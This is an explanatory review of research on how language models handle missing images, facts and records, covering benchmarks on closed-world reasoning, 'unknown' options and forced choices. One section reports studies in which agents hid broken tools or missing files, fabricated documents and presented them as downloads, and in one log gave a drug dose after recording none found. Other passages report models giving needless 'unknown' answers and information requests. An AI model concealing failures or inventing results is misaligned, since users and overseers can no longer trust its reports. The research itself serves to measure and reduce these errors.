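To find questions that don't need an image, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that the image is gone and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare this method with simply leaving out the image. In the guessing condition, they added a notice to the prompt that the image was gone and asked the model to guess from what it knew and explain its choice.

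Accuracy fell with the notice on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, better with it in 5 and equally well in 2. If the notice made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has at least two ways of working. When it detects that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the text. Otherwise, it behaves as though it could see an image, which lets it use hidden patterns that it would not use in the first case.

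The gap is probably real, but the experiment doesn't establish this explanation. The added text does at least three things: it reveals that the image is missing, asks for a guess and asks for a written reason. It also contradicts the preceding prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the image. Any of these could lower accuracy. A model told that the image is missing may also decline more often, and a declined question scores as wrong even if the model would have guessed correctly.

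Another possibility is that GPT-5.1 does best when the prompt resembles benchmark questions in its training data. An unusual sentence about a removed image would weaken that resemblance and produce the same gap, even without an imagined picture. Changing one part of the prompt at a time, such as saying that the image is missing without asking for a guess, would help to separate these explanations. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. The probes in *Mirage Probes* (2026) are meant to find more direct evidence inside the model.

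Whatever the mechanism, a benchmark builder who asks a model to guess will miss some of the questions that the model can answer without the image.

### Why a model fills in the picture

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour to training. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, learns from examples that each contain an image, a question and an answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

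Their argument starts with how much a model gains by looking at the image. Call the image V, the question Q and the answer A. For a model that uses the image, the lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the image and the question are known. For a model that ignores the image it is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference is the information that the image adds:

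H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The easier it is to predict answers without looking at the images, the less a model gains in training by looking. Suppose every question asks whether a scan shows a fracture, the scan always settles it, and 90% of the scans show none. A model that reads every scan perfectly has a loss of 0, while one that ignores the scans and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.47 bits. If half the scans showed a fracture, the lowest average loss a model could reach without looking would be 1 bit.

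Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of such a model is trained extensively on text before it is given any images. It can often predict the answer from the question alone, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

How far this applies depends on the subject. Across the ten domains studied, at least one of five commercial models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. But adding the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another. Where the gain is 77 points, a model that ignored the images would do badly in training.

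The argument so far explains why a model might neglect an image it has, and it extends to missing images. The loss depends only on the training examples, and Ahmed and colleagues assume that each one includes an image relevant to its question. What the model does without an image therefore never affects the loss. If one model declined to answer without an image and an otherwise identical model invented a diagnosis, both would have the same loss, so this kind of training does not favor declining.

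Something still has to determine what the model does. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it averages over the images that its training makes likely for that question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely an image v is given the question q, and p(a | q, v) is the probability of answer a given that question and image. The paper then simplifies the average to the answer for the single most likely image.

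That simplification can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to a chest X-ray being normal, 25% to pneumonia, 25% to fluid around the lungs and 20% to various rarer diseases. If it averages over these possibilities, it will name a disease in 70% of its replies, but if it uses only the most likely one, it will answer "normal" every time. Gemini 3 Pro's replies fit averaging better, because they were spread over many diagnoses, and "normal" was frequent but less common than disease.

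The last step explains why the answers lean toward disease. People tend to save and share images that show something noteworthy, and they ask about an image because something is visible in it. The images a model associates with a medical question will therefore show disease more often than a typical patient's scans, and so will the images it fills in.

The step about the loss is the strongest, since it follows from how training works if every example includes a relevant image. Commercial models probably don't meet that condition. Ahmed and colleagues cite VizWiz, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions about images, and the models that Asadi and colleagues tested sometimes detected that the image was missing. The averaging step is an assumption. The explanation for the lean toward disease came after Asadi and colleagues had reported that lean, so their result is not an independent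 test of it. A direct test would train one model mostly on normal scans and another mostly on abnormal ones, then ask both about a scan that was not supplied.

Ahmed and colleagues also measured the behaviour in ten models, using black images and real images that did not match the question. A wrong image is harder to detect than a missing one, because another patient's X-ray looks like the kind of image the question is about. Before any special training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the black and mismatched images. Adding such images to training, with declining as the right response, cut the range to between 3% and 18%. This fits the account, although the extra training might help whatever the original cause was.

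### Missing facts in financial questions

A text question can also leave out a fact needed to answer it. The answer to "How much will I get if I sell?" may depend on where the investor lives, which the investor may not mention. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions about Indian mutual funds, where public price records and tax rules make it possible to calculate the right answer for each type of investor.

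In one case, an investor wants to sell a holding in a bond fund that cost 500,000 rupees. A resident of India would receive 552,835 rupees, but a non-resident would receive only about 536,350 because the fund must withhold tax. Yadav and colleagues removed the investor's residency from the profile that the model could consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the resident's figure in all 20 runs without disclosing any assumption, which would overstate a non-resident's proceeds by about 16,500 rupees.

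Some investors wrote that they had "been investing" since 2021, which suggests regular payments. In all 81 answers that didn't state an assumption about this, the models defaulted to calculating the return on a single payment.

In a separate test, the model could get the missing fact by calling a tool, which is a function such as one that looks up an investor's profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro fetched the decisive fact in only 2 of 10 runs on its own, and in 1 of 10 when a tool's description mentioned the fact. When a tool or a one-line checklist required the fact before the model could go on, the model fetched it in 10 of 10. With only ten runs each, a mention could still have a moderate effect, but the difference between a mention and a requirement is too large to be a coincidence.

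Fetching a fact did not guarantee that the model would use it. In 15 other runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro always looked up the investor's non-resident status, but in 14 it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed the investor was a resident. GPT-4.1 fetched the required fact in 10 of 10 runs and got the answer wrong every time. For the non-resident, it quoted the payment before tax, even though it could state the withholding rule when asked. For a second investor, the error came from outdated training data. The model applied a tax rule that India had replaced since that data ended, and adding the current rule to the prompt corrected the answer in 5 of 5 runs.

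Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in earlier trials, and they tested only two investors. Their results therefore show how the error arises but don't measure how common it is. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, fetched the missing fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 runs.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was less careful in another test, where models received a single figure that had a vague label and did not measure what the user had asked for. For example, GPT-4.1 was asked how much new money had flowed into equity funds and received a figure labelled only "growth". The figure, about 850 billion rupees, was the change in the funds' total value, but GPT-4.1 reported it as the inflow, which was about 293 billion. On precisely worded questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash presented the supplied figure as the one requested in 27 of 42 answers,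 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 10 of 42.

These errors are hard to catch because a reviewer who compares the answer with the data will find the same number in both.

### Agents that do not report a failure

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps using tools, for example to search the web and open files. The user often sees only the final report. If the agent couldn't open a file and doesn't say so, the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

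In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that the models could not complete as requested. The table shows how often the models hid the problem.

| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28% (GPT-4.1) | 98% (Kimi K2) |
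| The file lacked the needed information | Answering without reporting the gap | 76% | 55% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder | Using the other file without disclosing it | 54% | 3% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98% (Llama 3.1 405B and a DeepSeek-V3.1 version) |
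| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 61% | 0% (GPT-5) | 83% (a DeepSeek-V3.1 version) |

The agents hid the problem more often when a file opened normally but lacked the answer than when the tool returned an error. An error message explicitly shows that something went wrong, whereas an agent has to notice a missing answer for itself.

When the requested document did not exist, some agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download, in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 never did this in that test. It labelled the files it wrote as synthetic. Guo and colleagues credit OpenAI's training against deception, but that training can't have covered every case. When GPT-5 had no download tool, it failed to report that the download was impossible in 73% of cases.

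"Deception" here means that the agent's final report implies more success than its steps achieved. It doesn't require an intention to mislead, so an agent that forgot an early error would also count. But some of the logs are hard to explain by forgetting. In one, the agent searched a file for a drug dose, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose.

The answer format was part of the cause, as in the multiple-choice tests. Many of the file-reading tasks required a particular format, such as one option from a list. For the three models that Guo and colleagues examined more closely, dropping this requirement cut the rate of unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also cut the rate of hidden problems, from 64–83% to 25–50%.

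Agents can also lack evidence because they never looked for it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a working tool. The tool returned a value that differed from what a model would probably remember, so answering from memory would give the wrong answer. The models failed to make a valid tool call in 12% to 29% of these tasks. Once they had called the tool, they invented data in at most 2.4% of the tasks. Guo's agents made up files much more often, probably because Soni's tools always returned something the models could use.

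The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so developers who use the same models in their own software may need to add similar instructions.

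## Reading silence in a record as "no" or as "unknown"

Sometimes a file opens normally but contains nothing about what the user asked. This silence means "no" if the file is a complete source, meaning that it lists every case the question covers. An airline's timetable is a complete source, so if it has no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the airline doesn't fly that route. The hypothetical archive of patient files was not a complete source for smoking, since 30 of the 80 files that didn't mention smoking belonged to smokers.

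### When silence justifies a "no"

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set two conditions for reading a source's silence as a "no". The source must be complete for its own scope, S(E), and that scope must contain the scope of the question, S(q) (formally, S(q) ⊆ S(E)).

In their example, a user asks whether any paper at a fictional conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model receives a list of titles, and none contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it shows the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the search may have missed a paper. The answer is also "unknown" if the list is the complete official index of the main track, because such a paper could be in another track. The titles are identical in all three cases, so the model can't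 determine the answer by reading them more carefully.

A justified "no" is only as reliable as its source. If a clerk forgot to enter a paper in the official index, the "no" is wrong even though the reasoning was sound.

### Three readings of the same record

Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, describes a small database of four teachers and three students that lists who teaches whom. Asked who does not teach student B, most people would name the two teachers not listed with B. But no names follow by strict logic, because the database contains no statement that anyone does not teach B.

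One remedy is to store the negative facts too. The database lists four of the 12 possible pairs of teacher and student, so it would need eight more entries. In a real database, negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world reading avoids storing them by treating as false anything the database doesn't state or imply, whereas the open-world reading leaves it unknown.

In a 1978 book chapter, Reiter stressed that the closed-world reading assumes complete knowledge of the subject. It can also produce contradictions. Suppose a doctor's note says only "pneumonia or heart failure". The note proves neither disease, so a closed-world reading treats both as false, which contradicts the note. Reiter showed that this can't happen if a database consists only of plain facts and if-then rules that each have a single conclusion.

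Most records are complete about some things and not others. Under a local closed-world reading, silence means "no" only where the record is complete. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built this into a program that carried out computer tasks by running commands. After running a command that lists every file in a folder, the program stored the list and the fact that it was complete. To check a statement, it first looked for a stored answer. If it found none, it checked whether the statement fell within an area it had marked as complete. If so, it answered "false", and otherwise "unknown".

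*Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* lists other formalisations of the idea, going back to 1989. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys ways to state, estimate or extract from text how complete a database is.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates all three readings with an example. According to a record, a piece of software called Service F passed its unit tests. Under a rule, a service may deploy to production (go live for users) if it passed unit tests and has deployment approval. The record contains nothing about approval, and the question is whether Service F may deploy.

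Under every reading, the answer would be "true" if the facts and rules implied that it may, and "false" if the record explicitly denied it. Neither is the case, so the answer depends on how one reads the silence. The last row of the table is a variation on the published example.

| Reading | What the record covers completely | May Service F deploy? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world | Nothing | Unknown |
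| Closed-world | Everything | No |
| Local closed-world | Approvals and permissions to deploy | No |
| Local closed-world | Approvals only | Unknown |

In the last row, the record shows that Service F has no approval, so the rule doesn't give it permission. But the service could have received permission another way, and the record may not list every permission. Silence can be read as "no" only if the record is complete for the fact in question, not just for a related one.

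### Silence in medical notes

Patient notes rarely state which topics they cover in full, and doctors record the absence of some symptoms more often than others. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* gives figures from the notes of 2,000 Dutch patients with lower respiratory tract infections. In 33% of the notes, doctors recorded that the patient had no fever, but in only 3% did they record that the patient was not coughing up phlegm. They recorded phlegm as present in 23% of the notes and did not mention it in 74%. A closed-world reading would put the share of patients with phlegm at 23%, but the notes are consistent with any share from 23% to 97%.

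Reading silence as "no" can make patients look healthier than they are. The HEART score, for example, estimates the risk of patients with chest pain, and 0 to 3 points mean low risk. Suppose the findings in a patient's note add up to two points, but the note has no result for troponin, a blood test worth up to two more. The true score is between 2 and 4, so the risk may be low or moderate. A program that treats the missing result as normal will report low risk.

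Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, compared two versions of a system on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six medical calculators. One version treated undocumented findings as normal. The other kept them as unknown and asked a simulated doctor about any that could change the patient's risk category. The first version was right in 91.2% of cases and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The second was right in 99.4% of cases and put 0.1% of patients in too low a category.

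The second version could get extra information, so the gap in accuracy doesn't come only from how the two versions read silence. Vera Zúñiga also selected the cases so that the note left the category open in half of them, which affects the error rate. But nearly all of the first version's errors were on the dangerous side. The documented facts settled the category in only 52% of 584 real case reports.

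Other medical projects therefore instruct the model to distinguish "no" from "unknown". The protocol of *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study of prostate scans, has a field for smoking and a rule that absence of mention is "null, never false". Such a rule doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had GPT-5.4 nano fill in 17 fields from real hospital summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin used three differently worded prompts, each reserving "no" for an explicit denial. Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Murin measured consistency rather than accuracy, so the figures don't show which prompt was right.

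Models can also be too cautious. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested them on clinical scores with missing inputs and found that they sometimes drew conclusions too early and sometimes declined to answer when they had enough information. They tended to fill in a plausible value for a missing input instead of checking whether other values would change the result.

### Working out whether a source is complete

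Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, to measure both kinds of error. Its main test has 2,500 pairs of synthetic items. Both items in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, which never include the fact the question is about. In one item, the source is complete for the question, so the right answer is "no". In the other, the source is partial, or complete only for a different scope, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that always gave the same answer would get half the items right but would never get both items in a pair right.

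The researchers tested three models with several prompts. The plain prompt asked whether the absence justified a negative answer but didn't explain when it does. Other prompts added the rule that "no" requires a source that is complete for the exact scope of the question. The first figure in each table cell is the share of "unknown" items that received a false "no", and the second is the share of "no" items that received a needless "unknown".

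| Model | Plain prompt | Rule | Rule and step-by-step reasoning | Rule and default to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% / 0.9% | 44.6% / 5.4% | 24.8% / 4.9% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% / 11.8% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 12.1% / 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% / 21.6% | 26.9% / 13.2% | 27.9% / 4.4% | 13.0% / 30.6% |

With the plain prompt, all three models leaned toward a false "no". Gemma-4-12B did so most strongly and almost never gave a needless "unknown".

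The last column adds an instructed default of answering "unknown" if the model was uncertain whether the source was complete. This halved Qwen's false "no" answers but more than doubled its needless "unknown" answers. In signal detection terms, with a "no" answer counted as a judgment that the source is complete, Qwen's sensitivity (d′) went from 1.73 to 1.63, while its criterion (c) went from −0.25 to +0.31. The instruction made the model less ready to answer "no" but did not make it better at telling complete sources from incomplete ones.

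Min and colleagues conclude that prompts redistribute errors rather than remove them. That describes Qwen's response to the default well, but not the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which by the same calculation raised d′ by about 0.6 in each of the three models compared with the rule alone.

The gains from reasoning depended on how the prompt described the source. Some pairs stated whether the list was complete, while others only implied it through the source's name. For instance, the same three titles came from a conference's "master index" in one item and from its "highlights digest" in the other. Across the four main prompts, models were right on 82.4% to 100% of the implicitly complete sources but only 0.0% to 27.9% of the implicitly partial ones. Reasoning step by step made Qwen and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse on the partial ones.

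The models could often apply the rule when they didn't have to infer whether the source was complete. With the rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 got both items right in 97.8% of the pairs that stated the coverage, but in only 10.6% of those that implied it. Another prompt had the models write down what the question and the source each covered before giving a verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source.

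A digest of highlights leaves things out by definition, yet no model got more than 32% of those items right with any of the four main prompts. Other names are arguably more ambiguous, since a "briefing summary" of a short list might well include everything. The labels also come from the researchers' templates rather than from human annotators.

### Real documents

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of questions about real documents. About half ask whether a phrase appears in any title in two collections of conference papers. The model gets the full list of titles from both collections, the full list from only one, or a partial list from both. The phrase never appears, so the right answer is "no" in the first case and "unknown" in the other two. The table shows how often the models were right.

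| Model and prompt | Both collections in full | One collection in full | Partial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |

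With the rule and reasoning, the models almost always detected when a whole collection was missing. Gemma and Claude Haiku 4.5 still usually treated a partial list as complete, as they had with the synthetic items.

With the plain prompt, Qwen gave mostly false "no" answers to the synthetic items but mostly needless "unknown" answers to questions about the paper collections. With the rule but no reasoning, it answered "unknown" to every question about the collections. A test on one kind of document therefore can't show which way a model will err on another.

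The remaining sets ask whether the warnings section of a drug label contains a certain phrase. The model sees the whole section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which carry a notice that they don't include everything. With the rule and reasoning, all three models got at least 85% right in every condition. The notice probably helped, since the models then didn't have to infer that the text was partial.

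These questions are easier than many that users ask, because they are about a document's wording, which a reader can always check in the full text. If a user asked whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease, even the complete warnings section might not justify a "yes", because it could omit a risk that nobody has studied.

### Following a stated reading

Each ClosureBench prompt states which reading applies and lists the kinds of fact that the record covers completely, so the model doesn't have to work out whether a source is complete. The benchmark has 320 scenarios like the deployment example, each with open-world, closed-world and local closed-world versions, for a total of 960 questions.

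In 128 of the scenarios, the record settles the answer, so every reading gives the same one. In the other 192, the right answer depends on the reading. Belardinelli and colleagues count one of these as correct only if the model gets all three versions right. The table compares this score with overall accuracy for six models, averaged over three runs. The last two columns cover the local closed-world versions of the 192 scenarios.

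| Model | Overall accuracy | Scenarios whose answer must change | Local reading, "no" is right | Local reading, "unknown" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
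| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that ignored the stated reading and always treated silence as unknown would get 70% of the questions right, but would never get all three versions of a changing scenario right. Llama 4 Scout did barely better than that overall. (Belardinelli and colleagues also report a fixed baseline with 90% overall accuracy and no changing scenario right. That is impossible, because at least one wrong answer in each of 192 scenarios would limit accuracy to 80%.)

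Mistral Medium 3.5 and the two DeepSeek models never gave a false "no" under the local reading, but they gave many needless "unknown" answers even though the prompt stated that the relevant list was complete. This mistake accounts for nearly all of Mistral Medium 3.5's roughly 42 errors per run. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear.

### Acting, choosing a source and updating

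Belardinelli and colleagues then tested how such mistakes affect an agent's decisions. In the first extension, the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When silence meant "no", the right action was to deny the request. In the deployment example, asking whether Service F has approval is unnecessary if the record lists every approval and every permission to deploy.

In the second extension, the facts came from a complete source and a partial one, and the model had to read silence as "no" in the complete source and as "unknown" in the partial one. The third extension was a three-turn conversation. No list was complete in the first turn, every list was complete in the second, and only some were complete in the third. In half of the conversations, the relevant list was still complete in the last turn, so the "no" from the second turn still held. The table shows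 error rates.

| Model | Needless request for information | Silence in complete source read as unknown | Silence in partial source read as "no" | Valid "no" dropped in the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23% | 29% | 0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 5% | 30% | 18% |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 77% | 8% | 79% |
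| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 71% | 3% | 97% |

Needless requests waste time, and Golden and colleagues built a program in 1994 partly to avoid them. In their example, a software agent looks for an Alaska Airlines flight under $80. If the airline lists all its flights and none is under $80, the software has no reason to contact travel agents as well. In ClosureBench, a needless request is usually less harmful than a wrong approval because it leaves the service undeployed.

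DeepSeek V4 Flash shows again that the direction of a model's errors can change with the task. In the main test, it never gave a false "no" under the local reading, but when given two sources, it treated silence in the partial source as "no" in 30% of cases.

In the three-turn conversations, the models almost always changed their answer when they needed to, but the weaker ones made mistakes when the answer should have stayed the same. They may have assumed that a shorter list of complete facts meant the answer should return to "unknown", without checking whether the relevant fact was still on the list.

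### Why the two benchmarks find opposite leans

With the plain prompt, CROWN-QA found mostly false "no" answers, while ClosureBench found mostly needless "unknown" answers. No model took both tests, so part of the difference may come from the models. The tasks also differ in a way that could explain the results.

Failing to account for completeness leads to opposite errors in CROWN-QA and ClosureBench. In CROWN-QA, the model answers "no" because the phrase isn't in the list, while in ClosureBench it answers "unknown" because it can't derive the permission, despite the statement that the source is complete. Claude Haiku 4.5's results offer some support for this explanation. Once the prompt stated the rule, which makes CROWN-QA more like ClosureBench, the model's needless "unknown" answers outnumbered its false "no" answers. Gemma and Qwen, however, still erred more often toward "no".

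The wording of the prompt may matter too. The plain prompt in CROWN-QA asks whether the absence justifies a negative answer and lists the negative label first. ClosureBench asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Braun found with legal questions that a change of wording alone can greatly shift a model's answers.

Both benchmarks rely mainly on text generated from templates, which is more uniform than real records. ClosureBench doesn't test paraphrases, and its agents don't use real tools. CROWN-QA covers three fairly small models and ClosureBench covers six, and neither includes the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since the 2025 model Llama 4 Maverick beat the 2026 models from DeepSeek and Mistral on ClosureBench.

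Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from the task by giving the same models two versions of the same records, one that states whether the records are complete and one that only implies it. Until then, developers who leave the model to infer whether a record is complete should check especially for false "no" answers. Those who state it in the prompt should also check for needless "unknown" answers and requests.

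## Adding an "unknown" or "other" option

The obvious fix for a forced choice is to add an option such as "unknown", "other" or "none of the above". But a model may choose the new option for questions it could have answered, or fail to choose it when no other option fits. In *Instruction Boundary*, GPT-3.5-turbo overused "unknown", while GPT-4o usually didn't choose it when it was correct.

### "Unknown" in true/false questions

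Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave 1,000 logic problems to three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Each problem had a set of facts and a conclusion that the facts either prove or disprove. The models first chose between "true" and "false", then saw the same problems with "unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models answered "unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding "unknown" to 2,000 four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

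Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that the extra option can cause it even without real uncertainty. But every "unknown" counts as an error when accuracy is calculated, so accuracy doesn't show whether "unknown" replaced a correct or an incorrect answer. The table shows average results per 100 true/false problems.

| Options | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
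| True, false | 79 | 21 | – |
| True, false, unknown | 59 | 6 | 35 |

The models chose "unknown" in place of about 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Among the problems they still answered, the share of right answers rose from 79% to 91%, and it rose for every model on both sets of problems. If the models had chosen "unknown" at random, the share would have stayed at about 79%.

The models also answered "unknown" to 85.1% of 600 other problems that really were open. Counting "unknown" as the "yes" answer gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.3. The models partly distinguished open problems from settled ones, but they were biased toward answering "unknown".

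Ling and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time to find the cause. The table shows the largest effect each change had on the share of "unknown" answers for any single model and problem set.

| Change | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| Labelling the options A, B and C | 6.3 points |
| Replacing "unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | 6.2 points |
| Moving "unknown" to first or second place | 4.1 points |
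| Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, from 0 to 2 | 7.4 points |

The most surprising result came from using random words as the extra option. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option matters, not its meaning.

Their results may have another explanation, because the three-option prompts also changed the instruction from deciding whether a conclusion is true or false to deciding whether it is true, false or undetermined. The random-word prompts used this new instruction too. A model given those three categories and the labels "True", "False" and "Triangular" can infer by elimination that "Triangular" means undetermined. The multiple-choice prompts had no such addition, which may partly explain why those results barely changed. A cleaner test would add a random word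 but keep the original instruction.

Adding an "unknown" option may also make the problems harder. With two labels, a model that can't prove a conclusion can answer "false" without disproving it, much as in a closed-world reading. When "unknown" is also available, the model needs to disprove the conclusion to justify answering "false".

One published example fits this explanation. The facts imply that Jack is human and state that Jack is either a human or a phone, so Jack can't be an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano answered "false" when it had two options. With three, it reasoned that nothing in the facts made Jack an iPhone and answered "uncertain". Ling and colleagues write that this reasoning had already refuted the conclusion, but it showed only that the model had found no proof that Jack is an iPhone. If this explanation is right, "unknown" should replace "false" more often than it replaces "true".

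Ling and colleagues then gave the models the problems they had called "unknown" again, told them that the answer could be worked out, and made them choose "true" or "false". The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a problem, they must have solved about 32% of the problems they had called "unknown" and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 68%. GPT-5.4-nano got only 52.5% right on one of the two sets, so it was mostly guessing there.

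When Ling and colleagues prompted the models to explain their "unknown" answers, the stated reason was insufficient information, rather than the model's own difficulty with the problem, in 94.6% to 100% of cases. This reason was always wrong, because the facts were enough to solve all of these problems. A user who sees "unknown" therefore can't tell whether the evidence is missing or the model has failed to use it.

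The other findings are also consistent with the problems being hard for the models. The models called two thirds of the same problems "unknown" in all three repeat runs, and they answered "unknown" more often when a proof needed more steps. Ling and colleagues argue that models often reach the right answer and then override it at the last step. But when a program analyzed the models' reasoning on the "unknown" problems, the reasoning pointed to the right label in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite one in 37.4%, which is too even a split to support that claim.

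Post-training raised the share of "unknown" answers in two small Gemma models but made little difference in two larger ones. The exact rates may not apply to the commercial models most people use, because a partner company hosted the tested versions, and Ling and colleagues warn that these versions perform very differently from the public ones.

### Where the "unknown" option stands

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) studied the position of the "unknown" option on questions where it was the right answer. The questions were ambiguous items from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. These items ask about people in a situation without giving enough information to answer, and a biased model may name the person who fits a stereotype. Han used a version of Qwen3.8-27B further trained for response style and safety.

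Each of 1,402 items appeared three times, with "unknown" in a different place each time. The model chose "unknown" 92.58% of the time when it came first, 95.36% when it came second and 95.22% when it came third. On 7.8% of the items, changing the order switched the model between "unknown" and a substantive answer.

A difference of under three points can decide whether a model passes a test. Han set a pass mark of 93% in advance, then scored 8,139 items under ten different sets of option orders. The scores ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, so the same model failed eight times and passed twice. Showing every item in all three orders, as Han did with the smaller set, removes this element of luck.

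### Models that can only choose from a list

A typed decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns one option and a probability for each. Developers use such models for jobs like routing customer requests because they are cheaper and faster than models that write an answer. Because a typed decision model doesn't write text, it can't reply that none of the options is right, as a chatbot can even when the prompt tells it to choose one.

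TypeSafe AI announced its decision model Jev on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions have a similar interface. TypeSafe recommends adding an option such as "other" for cases that the listed choices don't cover.

The probabilities for the choices in a list always add up to 1, even if every choice is wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave the three models lists with no correct choice. Some lists contained random choices, while others contained only the wrong choices from the original question. The table shows the models' mean confidence in their top choice without a "none of the above" option, and how often they chose that option when Munot added it.

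| Task | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool, random choices | 0.78 / 95% | 0.74 / 98% | 0.79 / 93% |
| Finding a relevant passage, random choices | 0.58 / 100% | 0.49 / 100% | 0.71 / 100% |
| Finding a relevant passage, original wrong choices | 0.61 / 84% | 0.67 / 88% | 0.65 / 79% |
| Naming the violated article in a human rights case with no violation | 0.83 / 37% | 0.87 / 7% | 0.87 / 17% |

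Across all of Munot's lists without a "none of the above" option, mean confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.87. An even split over ten choices would give each one 0.1. Adding the option worked well when the other choices were clearly unrelated to the question, but poorly for the human rights cases, where every choice was plausible. In those cases, Liquid d1 did not choose "none of the above" 93% of the time. Every such error found a violation where the court had found none.

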